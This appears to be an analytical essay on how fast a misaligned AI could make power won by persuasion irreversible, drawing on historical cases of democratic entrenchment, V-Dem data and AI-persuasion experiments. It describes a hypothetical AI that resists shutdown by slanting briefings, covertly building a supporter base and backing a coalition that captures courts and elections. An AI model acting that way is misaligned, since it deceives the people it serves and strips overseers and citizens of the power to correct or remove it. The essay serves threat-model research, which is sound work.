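# How fast a misaligned AI could make power won by persuasion irreversible

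## What it means for power won by persuasion to become irreversible

Power won by persuasion is control over public decisions that rests on people's convictions rather than on force or sabotage. Every politician who wins a free election has some. People who study the risks of advanced AI have begun to ask whether an AI system could gain it too, by winning over ministers, members of parliament, civil servants and voters who then act in its favour. At first, people could take the power back through an election, a court ruling or a revolt among the AI's supporters, but it is much less clear how long they could still do so.

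A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed review of the evidence, defines misalignment by behaviour, as a propensity to act in ways that conflict with what developers, users or society intend. That wording is safer because, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* points out, scientists cannot yet say whether today's systems have coherent goals. An AI's "goal" can simply mean the outcome that its actions keep pushing towards. Both documents list persuasion among the abilities that could help an AI escape human control, and both judge that current systems cannot yet do this.

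### An invented example

A hypothetical country has a parliament of 200 seats, an election every four years and a constitutional court of nine judges. One company's AI assistant drafts briefings for members of parliament, answers their mail and chats daily with much of the electorate. Training has unintentionally given the assistant the goal of stopping anyone from retraining it or switching it off.

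The first stage is influence over individuals. For example, a new bill would let a regulator order the shutdown of unsafe AI systems, and the chair of the technology committee asks for a summary from an AI assistant that has served her well for two years. Every sentence in the summary is true, but it gives the best arguments against the bill and only the second-best arguments for it. The bill dies in her committee, and she thinks she made up her own mind.

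A blog post, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, describes a similar case, in which an AI wants a busy politician to distrust a longtime adviser. The chief of staff mentions that the adviser is often away, a think tank publishes unflattering graphs, and constituents write in to complain. Much of this material traces back to the same AI. When the politician asks for the other side, the AI gives the weakest counterarguments available. The post claims that an AI could not convince people that 1+1=3, but could get most of them to accept something a little outside what they would normally believe, because trusting it has worked out well so often before. The post argues for this without testing it, but *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports experimental evidence that AI can be more persuasive than expert humans.

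In the second stage, an alliance that promises quick, cheap public services run by AI wins 112 seats and forms a government. Its officials, its voters and the organisations behind it make up an AI-backed coalition, meaning everyone whose support the AI has won, whether or not they know its aims. Most do not know them, and proof of what the AI is doing might turn these supporters against it. The prime minister's chief of staff would learn nothing new from such proof, because he has already guessed, and he keeps quiet because his career depends on the arrangement.

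By the third stage nobody can remove the coalition. Over several years the government fills five seats on the court, redraws the electoral districts, puts a loyalist in charge of counting the votes and gives the assistant the work of police dispatchers and tax inspectors. This process, in which a group in office eliminates the ways others could remove it, is called consolidation. Elections still take place on schedule, but the government's power no longer depends on persuasion, so it could stay in office even if most of the country changed its mind.

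### Why a coalition in office can still fall

Before it has consolidated power, the government in the example depends on many people who could obstruct or remove it. If twelve of its members of parliament change their minds, it loses its majority. Five judges can strike down its laws, and voters can vote it out after four years. It also needs police officers and clerks to carry out its orders. Each dependence gives opponents a route of reversal, or way to take power back. The three most important routes are elections, courts and defections, in which members of the ruling coalition withdraw their support or refuse orders.

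The idea that rulers depend on other people's beliefs is old. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, in *Of the First Principles of Government*, observed that force is always on the side of the governed, because they far outnumber their rulers, and concluded that government rests "on opinion only". Hume applied this to despots too. A Roman emperor might drive his subjects against their will, but he still had to keep the good opinion of his guards.

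Political scientists describe a similar dependence inside modern dictatorships. Boix and Svolik (2009) argue that a dictator shares power with allies only as long as they can credibly threaten to replace him by rebellion, because no outside authority can enforce the bargain. Svolik calls an autocracy "contested" while the allies can still use that threat and "established" once the dictator has monopolised power and they no longer can (summarised in Soro, *Concepts Slovik*). Countries moving from democracy to autocracy pass a comparable point. Dasanaike and Ekiert (2024) write that a country that is merely backsliding might still reverse course through elections, whereas "dictatorial drift" carries it on to full autocracy.

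None of these writers had AI in mind, and the AI case is worse in one respect. Hume's emperor always needed his guards. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) notes that even modern totalitarian states need people to staff their security services, and that those people can question or refuse orders. AI could take over that work. A ruler whose police, tax collection and surveillance ran on software would no longer be bound by Hume's maxim, as every past tyrant was. So an AI might make a familiar process more complete as well as faster.

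The AI would still be in use after the coalition lost power. If the opposition in the example wins the next election, its members may have taken their briefings from the same assistant, and the new committee chair may kill the same bill. Switching off the AI would also leave the coalition's voters and ministers with the convictions they had acquired. A change of government is therefore a lenient test of reversal, since the AI can keep its influence through one, but it does return the decision to people whom the AI has to persuade again.

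### The reversal window

The reversal window is the time from when the coalition takes office until no route of reversal has a realistic chance of success. Its start is easy to date because governments are sworn in on a particular day. No formal event marks its end, so people may not realise the window has closed until years later, when an election or lawsuit that should have worked fails.

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that the date to watch is the point of no return, after which people who want to change course can no longer do much about it. That date may fall years before any AI visibly runs anything. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, AI is not very capable except at persuasion, but persuasion tools have made politics so tribal that nobody can get governments to take the danger seriously. Kokotajlo also allows that people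 might lose their influence over several years rather than in one day. Gradual loss seems more realistic when a government is consolidating power, since it captures a court one seat at a time. Any single date for the point of no return is then an approximation that depends on how small a chance of changing course still counts as realistic.

This is one reason to treat "irreversible" as a matter of degree. Definitions of AI loss of control already allow for this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the phrase for cases in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole classification on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible". In the example, opponents could at first remove the government through an election campaign. Later it might take a general strike, and later still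 a mutiny or a civil war. At some point in that progression, most people would say the coalition's power had become irreversible, although it could in principle still fall.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, ranks scenarios by severity, meaning how many people they harm and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it is under way. It reserves its top category, "strict" loss of control, for events such as human extinction, and excludes the slow disempowerment of humanity as too uncertain. A government that nobody can remove is hard to place in this scheme, because it could score very high on persistence while daily life went on much as before. That calm would give people less reason to act while they still could.

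It also matters who has lost control, and of what. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. It stresses that control is not all or nothing, since one group can lose it while another keeps it, and a group can lose it at one level but not at others. Voters in the example might lose the ability to change the national government while still choosing their mayors. The paper also breaks control into several parts, including a working loop of sensing what is going on, deciding what to do and intervening. Persuasion distorts what the public senses, so people see no reason to remove the government, while consolidation disables intervention, so they could not remove it even if they saw a reason to.

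During this window, the coalition works through the steps of consolidating power, which have generally taken elected rulers years. Before it finishes, somebody has to notice the problem, convince enough others and act through a route that is still open. An AI could help the coalition move faster and keep its opponents confused for longer.

The outcome does not change smoothly with speed, because some routes to removing a coalition open only on fixed dates. Suppose the coalition in the example takes office just after an election, with the next one 48 months away. If consolidation takes 60 months, voters get one real chance to remove it. They still get that chance if the AI shortens consolidation to 50 months, but not if it shortens it to 40. Judges and defectors can act at any time, provided they have noticed something wrong.

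Opponents may have their own AI systems, which should help them. But according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, when both sides have access to the best persuasive systems, leverage could flow to whoever builds and controls those systems. If both sides rely on the same misaligned system, opponents will get no help from it.

### Two accounts of how the clock starts

*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, a blog post, gives the fullest explanation of why an AI would seek support from voters and officials. It describes an AI that is good at shaping beliefs but cannot yet seize power plants, factories or weapons without a serious risk of being detected and shut down. Because the AI runs in a few large data centres, its owners or a worried government could shut it down, and a failed attempt to seize physical power would give them a reason to. Winning supporters is safer,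 and each small gain in support makes a shutdown less popular, which gives the AI more freedom to win the next supporter. The AI tries to take physical assets only when enough people would object to its removal. The "cocoon" is this protective layer of human goodwill.

The post predicts a movement like other political movements rather than mass hypnosis, with members ranging from true believers to opportunists and different messages for each. Another version of the post estimates that 25 to 30 percent of the public take up fanatical new beliefs fairly readily. Institutions then start to cater to that base, and the upper classes follow out of conviction or self-interest. The post bases the percentage on a reading of history and gives no data for it.

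The author calls the whole idea very uncertain and says it requires AI progress to stall for a long time at the level where persuasion works and force does not, with one AI far ahead of the rest. If many different groups had capable systems, at least one of those systems would probably try something quicker. In late 2025, the author rated this single-leader condition only 2 and AI's ability to influence people 3, on a scale where 10 most favours the scenario. The influence score now looks low given the 2026 results on persuasion, and the single-leader condition is the bigger obstacle. The argument about risk also has a gap, because a thousand steps that are each unlikely to draw attention can still add up to a campaign that somebody is quite likely to notice.

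If the argument holds, the AI may have spent years building its base and its friendships inside institutions before the government is sworn in, so the coalition would start consolidating power with a lead. The AI would also be easiest to stop during those years, because the courts and the press are still independent, but nobody would yet have an obvious reason to try.

Kulveit and colleagues describe an unplanned loss of human influence. On their account, states look after their citizens partly because citizens vote and partly because states need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over those roles, states need their citizens less, and governments face less pressure to listen to them. They compare this to rentier states, which are funded by oil revenue instead of taxes and so can be less responsive. Companies and governments would adopt AI for ordinary competitive reasons,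 and voting might continue but have less and less effect. They argue that the result could be an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* would class this as passive loss of control and the cocoon as active, and its chapter on loss of control covers only the active kind.

The argument is mostly theoretical, and the oil states show only that governments become less accountable when they need their citizens less, not that accountability disappears. Kulveit and colleagues also put no dates on the process. It is hard to time because the state's need for its people declines slowly, and no event, such as a coalition forming or a leader being sworn in, marks the start.

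The two accounts can also combine. A coalition that came to power in a country with human police officers, tax inspectors and court clerks would have to replace them or win them over, and each of them could refuse. If the state had already automated those jobs to save money, that part of consolidating power would be done before the coalition took office, and far fewer people would be left who could defect.

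## How long past rulers took to entrench themselves

Rulers who reached office through votes, or through bargains with other politicians, have taken anywhere from eighteen months to more than two decades to make themselves hard to remove. Benito Mussolini in Italy and Adolf Hitler in Germany did it quickly, while Hugo Chávez in Venezuela and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Turkey took much longer. Viktor Orbán in Hungary took most of the steps in one four-year term but never completed the process. Nobody has yet seen an AI-backed coalition try this, so these histories are the nearest available baseline.

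The table lists four points in each case, with the time since the leader took office in brackets. A legislature counts as disabled once it can no longer block him. Courts count as captured once judges he chose, or courts he created, decide the political cases. The last column involves the most judgement, because a government can tilt an election heavily and still lose it.

| Leader | Took office | Legislature disabled | Courts captured | Electoral defeat closed off |
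|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mussolini | October 1922 | December 1925 (3 years) | November 1926 (4 years) | November 1926 (4 years) |
| Hitler | January 1933 | March 1933 (7 weeks) | April 1933 to April 1934 (2 to 15 months) | July 1933 (5 months) |
| Chávez | February 1999 | August to December 1999 (6 to 10 months) | December 2004 (almost 6 years) | Not in his lifetime; 2016 to 2018 under his successor (17 to 19 years) |
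| Erdoğan | March 2003 | July 2016 to July 2018 (13 to 15 years) | September 2010 to July 2016 (7 to 13 years) | Not completely; main rival jailed in March 2025 (22 years) |
| Orbán | May 2010 | May 2010 (two-thirds majority from the start) | 2013 (about 3 years) | Never; rules strongly in his favour by April 2014 (4 years) |

### The five timelines

Mussolini started from the weakest position. King Victor Emmanuel III made him prime minister at the end of October 1922, while armed Fascist squads were converging on Rome, but his party held only 35 of the 535 seats in the Chamber of Deputies. Parliament gave him decree powers for a year, and in 1923 it passed a law giving two-thirds of the seats to whichever list came first with at least a quarter of the vote. His list won in April 1924 after a violent campaign. Two months later Fascists murdered the Socialist deputy Giacomo Matteotti, and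 for half a year the government could well have fallen. Opposition deputies walked out and waited for the king to dismiss Mussolini, but the king did not. A law of December 1925 allowed Mussolini to govern without parliament's confidence. In November 1926 he banned the opposition parties, expelled their deputies and set up a special tribunal for political crimes.

Hitler entrenched himself much faster, in about 18 months. President Paul von Hindenburg appointed him chancellor on 30 January 1933. After a fire in the parliament building four weeks later, Hindenburg signed a decree suspending civil liberties, and the police arrested large numbers of Communists. On 23 March, with the Communist deputies in custody or in hiding and stormtroopers in the chamber, parliament voted by 444 to 94 to let the cabinet make laws without it. A civil service law in April removed Jewish and politically unwelcome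 judges, and by mid-July the Nazis had outlawed every other party. Hindenburg could still have dismissed Hitler until his own death on 2 August 1934. Hitler then took over the president's powers, and the armed forces swore a personal oath to him that same day.

Chávez won the presidency in December 1998 with 56 percent of the vote and moved quickly at first. Voters approved a constituent assembly, his supporters took more than nine-tenths of its seats, and by the end of 1999 it had written a new constitution and dissolved the old Congress and Supreme Court. The new court was still independent enough in 2002 to decline to try officers accused of a coup that had removed Chávez for two days. In 2004 his allies in the legislature enlarged the court from 20 to 32 seats and filled the new seats with loyalists. Even so, Chávez lost a constitutional referendum in 2007, and the opposition won the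 legislature in 2015, two years after his death. His successor, Nicolás Maduro, then kept the opposition from taking power through elections. The courts stripped the new legislature of its powers, and the authorities blocked a recall vote and barred leading opponents from the 2018 presidential election.

Erdoğan faced an army and a constitutional court that regarded his party as a threat. In 2008, five years into his rule, the court came within one vote of banning it. A referendum in 2010 let him reshape the senior judiciary. After a failed coup in July 2016, he governed by emergency decree and dismissed about 4,000 judges and prosecutors. In 2017 voters narrowly approved constitutional amendments that transferred executive power to the presidency from 2018. The opposition still won Istanbul and Ankara in 2019. In March 2025 the authorities jailed Istanbul's mayor, Ekrem İmamoğlu, Erdoğan's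 strongest rival.

Orbán had an advantage that the others lacked, because in 2010 his party turned 53 percent of the vote into 68 percent of the seats, enough to change the constitution on its own. He put allies in charge of media regulation within a year, enlarged the Constitutional Court from 11 judges to 15, and had appointed most of its members by 2013. A new election law redrew the districts and cut the number of seats from 386 to 199. In April 2014 his party won two-thirds of those seats with 45 percent of the list vote. These changes made defeat less likely, but he still lost office in the April 2026 election.

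Four years after taking office, Mussolini and Hitler had finished entrenching themselves, and Orbán had the courts and the election rules he wanted. Chávez had a new constitution but had just survived a coup and a national oil strike. Erdoğan had captured almost no institutions. Their resources and obstacles explain the gap better than their energy or planning. The quick rulers had either men willing to use violence or enough legislative seats to rewrite the rules lawfully, while Erdoğan had to wear down institutions that could veto him.

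### Why conservatives thought they could control Hitler

Hitler became chancellor because a group of conservatives believed he would work for them. They wanted to end parliamentary government and had influence with the president, but they had few voters. In November 1932, the main conservative party won about 8 percent of the vote, against 33 percent for the Nazis. But the Nazis had lost two million votes in four months and were short of money. Franz von Papen, the former chancellor who brokered the deal, saw Hitler as a partner with a mass following and a weakening bargaining position.

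The conservatives had also put safeguards in place against him. The cabinet held only two Nazis besides Hitler. Papen became vice-chancellor, with the right to be present whenever Hitler met President Hindenburg, and took formal charge of Prussia, where about three-fifths of Germans lived. The army answered to a general Hindenburg had picked. Hindenburg could dismiss a chancellor, and three had left office in the previous eight months after losing his support. Papen reportedly told a doubting fellow conservative that within two months they would have squeezed Hitler into a corner until he squeaked.

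Those safeguards depended on particular people being willing and able to use them. Hermann Göring, nominally Papen's subordinate in Prussia, ran the police there and enrolled some 50,000 stormtroopers and other nationalists as auxiliaries. The army minister, Werner von Blomberg, turned out to admire Hitler. Once the cabinet could make laws without the president's signature, Papen's access to Hindenburg was much less useful. The conservative leader Alfred Hugenberg, who had received two ministries in the deal, resigned in June 1933. A year later Papen criticised the regime in public, and within two weeks it had murdered two of his associates and put him under house arrest.

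The conservatives should have asked who commanded the police instead of counting cabinet seats. Hitler had published his aims, so they could not claim ignorance.

### How often the decline of a democracy is reversible

The five rulers are famous because they went far in entrenching themselves, so their careers cannot show how often such attempts fail. V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg, tries to count every case. Thousands of country experts rate political institutions, and the project combines many of their ratings into an Electoral Democracy Index that runs from 0 to 1. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) explains how to use the index to identify autocratization episodes, which are periods in which a country becomes substantially less democratic. An episode begins when the index drops by at least 0.01 in a year, and it counts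 only if the total fall reaches 0.10. It ends when the index rises by 0.03 in one year or by 0.10 over five years, or when five years pass without another drop of 0.01.

A U-turn is an episode that leads into a recovery. Nord and colleagues require the recovery to begin within five years of the end of the decline, so that most countries have time for at least one election. They admit that the cut-off is arbitrary, and it produces some odd results. Argentina's military regime of 1966 to 1973 counts as part of a U-turn, but its regime of 1976 to 1983 does not, because the gap between decline and recovery was six years.

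Between 1900 and 2023, 99 episodes of decline toward autocracy began in democracies, 64 of them since 1994. In roughly 80 percent, the country became an autocracy, usually one that still held elections of some kind. Only nine countries stopped the decline before democracy broke down, but in 46 percent of the 99 episodes, the decline was reversed after the breakdown. An opposition therefore often still has a chance to succeed after democracy breaks down.

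In countries that reversed a democratic decline, the decline stopped within about four years of its onset on average, and the reversal came within about six, according to a January 2025 policy brief from V-Dem. V-Dem compares this to one electoral cycle. It also found that, with the possible exception of Bolivia, no democracy that broke down has returned to its earlier level after an episode lasting more than ten years, and it concluded that reversal by then is "close to impossible".

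These averages are an imperfect guide to an AI-backed coalition. V-Dem counts from when its index begins to fall, whereas the reversal window starts when the coalition takes office, and the two dates can be years apart. The U-turns also include countries that the Allies freed from Nazi occupation and countries where coup leaders soon handed power back, such as Turkey, whose U-turn after its 1980 coup took three years. Nord and colleagues also list two cases of pushback against elected rulers, North Macedonia and Moldova, which took fourteen and nine years from the first decline to the end of the recovery. Two cases prove little, but removing an elected ruler and repairing the damage may well take longer than the average U-turn.

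The pace of decline also varies widely among elected leaders. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader measure, the Liberal Democracy Index, which adds checks on the executive and civil liberties. The American score fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025. A fall that large took Orbán more than four years, Serbia's Aleksandar Vučić eight, and Erdoğan about a decade. However, a fast fall does not necessarily mean that a leader is entrenched. Experts reassess the quality of elections only in election years, so the election part of the 2025 American score still reflects the 2024 vote. The drop comes from the rest of the index, with checks on the president, the rule of law, civil rights and freedom of expression among the worst affected. The comparison still shows that the pace can differ several times over for reasons unrelated to AI.

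### Why elections usually go last

Rulers tend to dismantle democratic institutions in a recognisable order. In *Institutional Order in Episodes of Autocratization*, Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues (2022) studied 69 completed episodes of autocratization that began in democracies, using 31 indicators of government accountability. The indicators fall into three groups: parliament and the courts, the media and civil society, and elections and parties. They put the indicators on comparable scales and examined them in pairs. For example, if judicial independence was lower than the quality of elections through most of an episode, they inferred that judicial independence had declined first.

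Parliamentary oversight and the courts generally declined first, followed by the media and civil society, and then elections. The right to vote and the existence of rival parties survived longest. The researchers were a little surprised, because older work on the collapse of democracies between the world wars had led them to expect attacks on the press and protest groups first. *How Autocratization Unfolds* (Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2025) finds the same order in a revised analysis of 63 episodes.

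In established democracies, rulers more often attacked journalists, academics and civic groups first, probably because the courts and electoral authorities were harder targets. In newer democracies, they tended to take control of the courts and electoral authorities sooner. Since 1994, attacks on the courts have come earlier and attacks on the media later. The 2022 paper suggests that recent leaders of this type took office without resistance because few people saw them as a danger to democracy. Chávez, for example, promised better democracy when he campaigned.

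The method compares levels, so an institution that was already weak when the episode began can look like one that fell early. It also ignores the time between steps, so it cannot show how long any stage took. Other evidence roughly supports the same sequence, though. Williamson, Akor and Edgell (2024), in *Democracy in Trouble*, found that the usual targets were the media, civil society and the judiciary. *Democracy Report 2026* finds that media censorship has worsened in 32 of the 44 countries now becoming less democratic, while elections have become less free and fair in only 20. Legislative oversight has weakened in just 19, which fits the sequence less well, but some of the 44 were already autocracies and may have had little oversight left to lose.

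A popular ruler has reason to leave elections intact until late, because he expects to win them and winning lets him claim to speak for the people against judges and reporters. Elections can therefore still reverse his power after other routes have closed. Unfortunately, the institutions that fall first are the ones most likely to discover that something is wrong. A parliamentary committee can demand documents, and a newspaper can publish what a clerk has noticed. Without either, people may still be able to vote the government out but see no reason to.

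In the 2022 paper, parliamentary oversight and the independence of the election authority tended to decline earlier in episodes where democracy broke down than in episodes where it survived. Such early declines could serve as a warning sign, but only seven of the 69 democracies survived, so the difference might be chance.

### Doubts about the recoveries and the ten-year limit

Many of the recoveries did not last. Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, checked whether countries that had returned to democracy kept roughly the same democracy score for the next five years. Before 1994, about four in five did. Since then, nearly 90 percent have not, although five of the recent recoveries ended in 2022, too recently for the data to show whether they lasted. Even the two countries that kept their scores, Mali and Malawi, were no longer democracies by the sixth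 year.

This is partly because a defeated government leaves its appointees and laws in place. In Poland, judges appointed under the previous government obstructed the next one. New leaders also find they like the powers they inherit. Zambia's opposition won a celebrated victory in 2021, but by 2025 the country had slipped back to the border of autocracy under the new government. In Sri Lanka, the old ruling family returned. Mahinda Rajapaksa lost the presidency in 2015, and his brother won it four years later.

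Zambian voters removed their government, but its successor then behaved badly. That would still count as a reversal when measuring the window, though perhaps a smaller victory. The danger with a misaligned AI is closer to what happened in Sri Lanka, where the ousted leaders returned to power. The AI could keep influencing voters and officials after its coalition lost, and help put the same people back in office. V-Dem's 46 percent is therefore too optimistic as an estimate of how often a country would get rid of such a coalition for good.

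Unfinished cases distort the figures as well. V-Dem reports that democracy broke down in 41 of the 49 episodes since 1994 with a known outcome, or 84 percent. The other 15 were still under way in 2023 with democracy intact. V-Dem can count a breakdown as soon as democracy fails, but it has to wait until the decline stops to count a survival. The breakdown rate would be 64 percent if all 15 democracies survived and 88 percent if none did.

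The same problem affects the U-turn figures, in the other direction. Nord and colleagues count declines that began in autocracies as well as democracies, and report that 70 percent of those that ended between 1994 and 2022 turned around. Another 40 were still in progress when the data ended in 2022. If none of those turned around, the share would drop to 37 percent. The true share is presumably somewhere between the two, which is a wide range for estimating the odds.

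The ten-year limit concerns declines in democracy that last more than ten years, and it asks whether a country returns to its earlier level of democracy. It does not show that a ruler who has lasted ten years is safe. The Gambia lost its democracy in a coup in 1994, and voters removed the coup's leader in 2016. An election in Montenegro ended almost three decades of rule by one party in 2020. Orbán was defeated after sixteen years, although Hungary's return to its former level of democracy would take longer to establish. "Close to impossible" is therefore too strong when the question is whether a government can still lose power.

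Late reversals would also be rare even if rulers never entrenched themselves, because fragile governments tend to fall first. Suppose half of all new autocratic governments are fragile, with a 40 percent chance of losing power each year, and half are sturdy, with a 2 percent chance. The average chance of removal in the first year is 21 percent. After five years most of the fragile governments have gone, and the average chance for those that remain is about 5 percent a year. After ten years it is just over 2 percent. The average falls as it would if rulers were entrenching themselves, although no government in the example has become harder to remove.

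Real governments surely differ from the start. *The Value of Tyrannophobia*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, summarises an argument by the political scientists Jason Brownlee and Kenny Miao that wealth protects democracies from collapse. Nord and colleagues leave open whether lasting democratic declines have different causes from those that reverse. The answer affects how much an AI's speed would matter. If rulers entrench themselves by using their time in office to replace judges and rewrite election laws, an AI that did ten years of this work in two would drastically shorten the window for reversal. If the lasting regimes were sturdy from their first day, the country's wealth and the strength of its institutions would matter more than the coalition's pace.

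Both explanations are probably partly right. The timelines show real entrenchment, since Orbán's opponents faced a different court and electoral map in 2014 than in 2010. But steps like these cannot account for all of the drop in reversals after ten years, so using that drop to measure how fast rulers consolidate power would exaggerate what they achieved.

### What carries over to an AI-backed coalition

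Chávez, Erdoğan and Orbán entrenched themselves slowly and mostly lawfully, and their cases resemble the AI case more than the quick ones do. Mussolini and Hitler had private armies before they had power, and both used them to frighten parliament. An AI that won power by persuasion would start without such a force. Its coalition could still attempt a self-coup, in which a leader already in office takes new powers illegally, but it would need soldiers and police to go along with it. The eighteen months Hitler took is therefore a poor central estimate, although it shows how fast a ruler can consolidate power once the police are on his side.

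The bargain of January 1933 applies better to an AI than the violence that followed. Like Papen, some of an AI's allies would probably have aims of their own and think they were using their partner. They might point to safeguards such as a contract with the developer or a minister who signs off on every decision. These safeguards would fail as Papen's did if the person meant to use them no longer wanted to, or had come to depend on the AI for information. Other allies would be in a worse position than Papen because they would not know they had a partner to control.

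The AI's secrecy is the largest difference from the historical cases. Italians and Hungarians knew who was gathering power, so opponents could organise against him, but people cannot organise against a ruler they have not noticed. Secrecy also makes the AI's coalition more likely to break up, because many supporters might leave if they learned what they had been supporting, whereas Orbán's voters knew they were choosing him. We cannot tell from the historical record which effect would be larger.

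An AI might also avoid the mistakes that have saved other democracies. Williamson and colleagues compared five democracies that survived an attack from their own leaders with similar ones that did not. Where democracy survived, the leaders had made serious policy blunders or miscalculations that cost them their positions. A government advised by a very capable AI might make fewer of these, so past rates of reversal might overstate the opposition's chances. But ministers often ignore good advice, and an AI that had never helped to run a country could make new kinds of mistakes.

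Human rulers also age and die. Hindenburg's death removed the last check on Hitler, and Chávez's death left his movement with a less popular leader. An AI could outlast several prime ministers, so its coalition would not depend on one person's health or charm.

Orbán is probably the most useful comparison, because he won an election, used little violence, and changed the courts and electoral rules within about four years. He could do that only because he had two-thirds of the seats. The invented coalition described earlier has 112 of 200 seats. If the country's constitution also requires a two-thirds vote for amendments, the coalition is 22 votes short, and the AI would have to win them from opposition members.

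## Persuading many officials at the same time

A human lobbyist who wanted those 22 votes would have to see opposition members one after another. An AI system can run many copies of itself at once, so it could talk to all 88 opposition members on the same afternoon. The copies would follow one plan, and each could use what the others had just learned.

In the main experiments comparing AI with expert persuaders, a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A lobbyist who spent that long with each of the 535 members of the US Congress, with no gaps between conversations, would need about 125 hours, or roughly three working weeks. Copies of an AI would need 14 minutes if every member agreed to talk at the same time.

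Contacting every member of Congress at once would save three weeks, which is very little next to the four years Orbán spent on Hungary's courts and election rules. An industry with 100 lobbyists could speak to every member in an hour and a quarter. Parallel contact matters more when each person needs many conversations and when aides must be persuaded as well as members. If every member had ten influential aides, a single persuader working 2,000 hours a year would need almost seven years to have ten conversations with each of the 5,885 people. The AI could finish as soon as they had all found time for ten conversations.

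Speed would also give members less chance to warn each other. Because the AI would know where all 88 stood, it could truthfully tell a hesitant member that eleven colleagues would switch if she did. Party whips already do this, but they have only a few assistants and often have to guess where members stand.

Getting officials to talk at all may be harder than persuading them. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, worked with a political organisation that tried to arrange meetings between 191 congressional offices and its local members who had donated to campaigns. They found that donations made access easier. An AI that approached officials from outside would have to compete with other petitioners for their time, but an assistant that officials already use to summarise bills would already have access to them.

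### How AI compares with expert human persuaders

The best evidence on AI's persuasive skill comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four experiments by researchers at Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. The experiments involved 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people recruited online. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with either an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and then rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

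The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard, including prizes of up to £1,000 for the best in every group except members of the public.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift in opinion compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues, and typically about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 points |
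| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | About 8 hours of paid research on issues they had chosen | 8.3 points |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | Another 8 hours studying the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 points |

The AI systems shifted opinion by about 13 points. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48 percent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the different groups of human persuaders. The researchers estimated a separate effect for each human persuader, and none exceeded the AI average.

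Coaching let the debaters read the AI's instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved people, and check what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made about 50% more factual claims per conversation, but their gain in persuasiveness was small enough to be due to chance.

The AI lost its advantage only when the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. Debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken a minute and a half over each, while the AI had produced 294 words in under a second. Under the limits, the AI did no better than the coached debaters, and its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. The people being persuaded were also poor at noticing false claims.

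The AI's edge over experts therefore seems to come from how much it writes in a given time, so a limit on message length might remove that edge. But even the slowed-down AI was as persuasive as a coached debating champion, and an AI company could run 535 copies of it, whereas the researchers could recruit only four world champions. In a campaign to persuade a whole legislature, the number of copies may matter more than the few extra points of persuasion.

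In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence over the control group, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. The result is relevant to politicians because voting is also an action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizeable effects on political behaviour, in experiments that measured attitudes and actions separately. Conversations packed with information seem to work less well on actions than on opinions. Attitudes and actions do not always change together, so a politician who privately comes to agree with the AI may still vote with her party.

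### Why officials may be harder to persuade

The conversion rates transfer badly to the invented parliament. If 48 percent of the 88 opposition members changed sides, the AI would gain 42 votes, nearly twice what it needs. But the human persuaders' rates would yield between 21 and 30 votes, which implies that a good team of canvassers could also win roughly enough votes for a constitutional majority. That is implausible, because legislators tend to vote with their party.

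Officials may be harder to persuade than people taking an online survey, who lose nothing by changing their minds. A member of parliament has aides who check what she reads, a party that can end her career, and opponents who will quote her past statements against her. The survey participants had also chosen to take part and were talking to strangers. Knowledge of the issue may offer some protection too, since the AI's lead over humans was 5.4 points among people who knew the issue fairly well and 7.0 among those who knew less.

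Experiments on serving legislators suggest that facts alone rarely persuade them. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, worked with three lobbyists who sent or presented policy research to randomly chosen members of two US state legislatures. The lobbyists did not increase support for their bills in any of the four experiments. Three of the experiments are weak tests because they measured whether legislators tweeted their support, and hardly any did.

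The remaining experiment used face-to-face briefings on bills to help military veterans. Legislators sponsored 16 percent of the bills when nobody had briefed them, 14 percent when a veterans' advocate had, and 27 percent when a member of the legislature's own staff had given them the same information. Some of the staffer's advantage came from happening to get more popular bills. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimated the increase at about 4 points, and the estimate was uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero. But an experiment with the same staffer a year earlier had found an increase of about 5 points, so the effect is probably real.

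This difference between the lobbyist and the staffer is the most useful result for an AI in the research on legislators. An AI that contacted 88 members unprompted would be in the lobbyist's position, and the members would probably discount what it told them. The assistant in the invented example is in the staffer's position, because the committee chair asked for its summary and thinks of it as working for her.

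Personal contact also seems to matter. Camp and colleagues describe another experiment in which lobbyists won over legislators' aides by taking them to dinner but not by meeting them in the capitol building. An AI cannot do this itself, but its human allies can.

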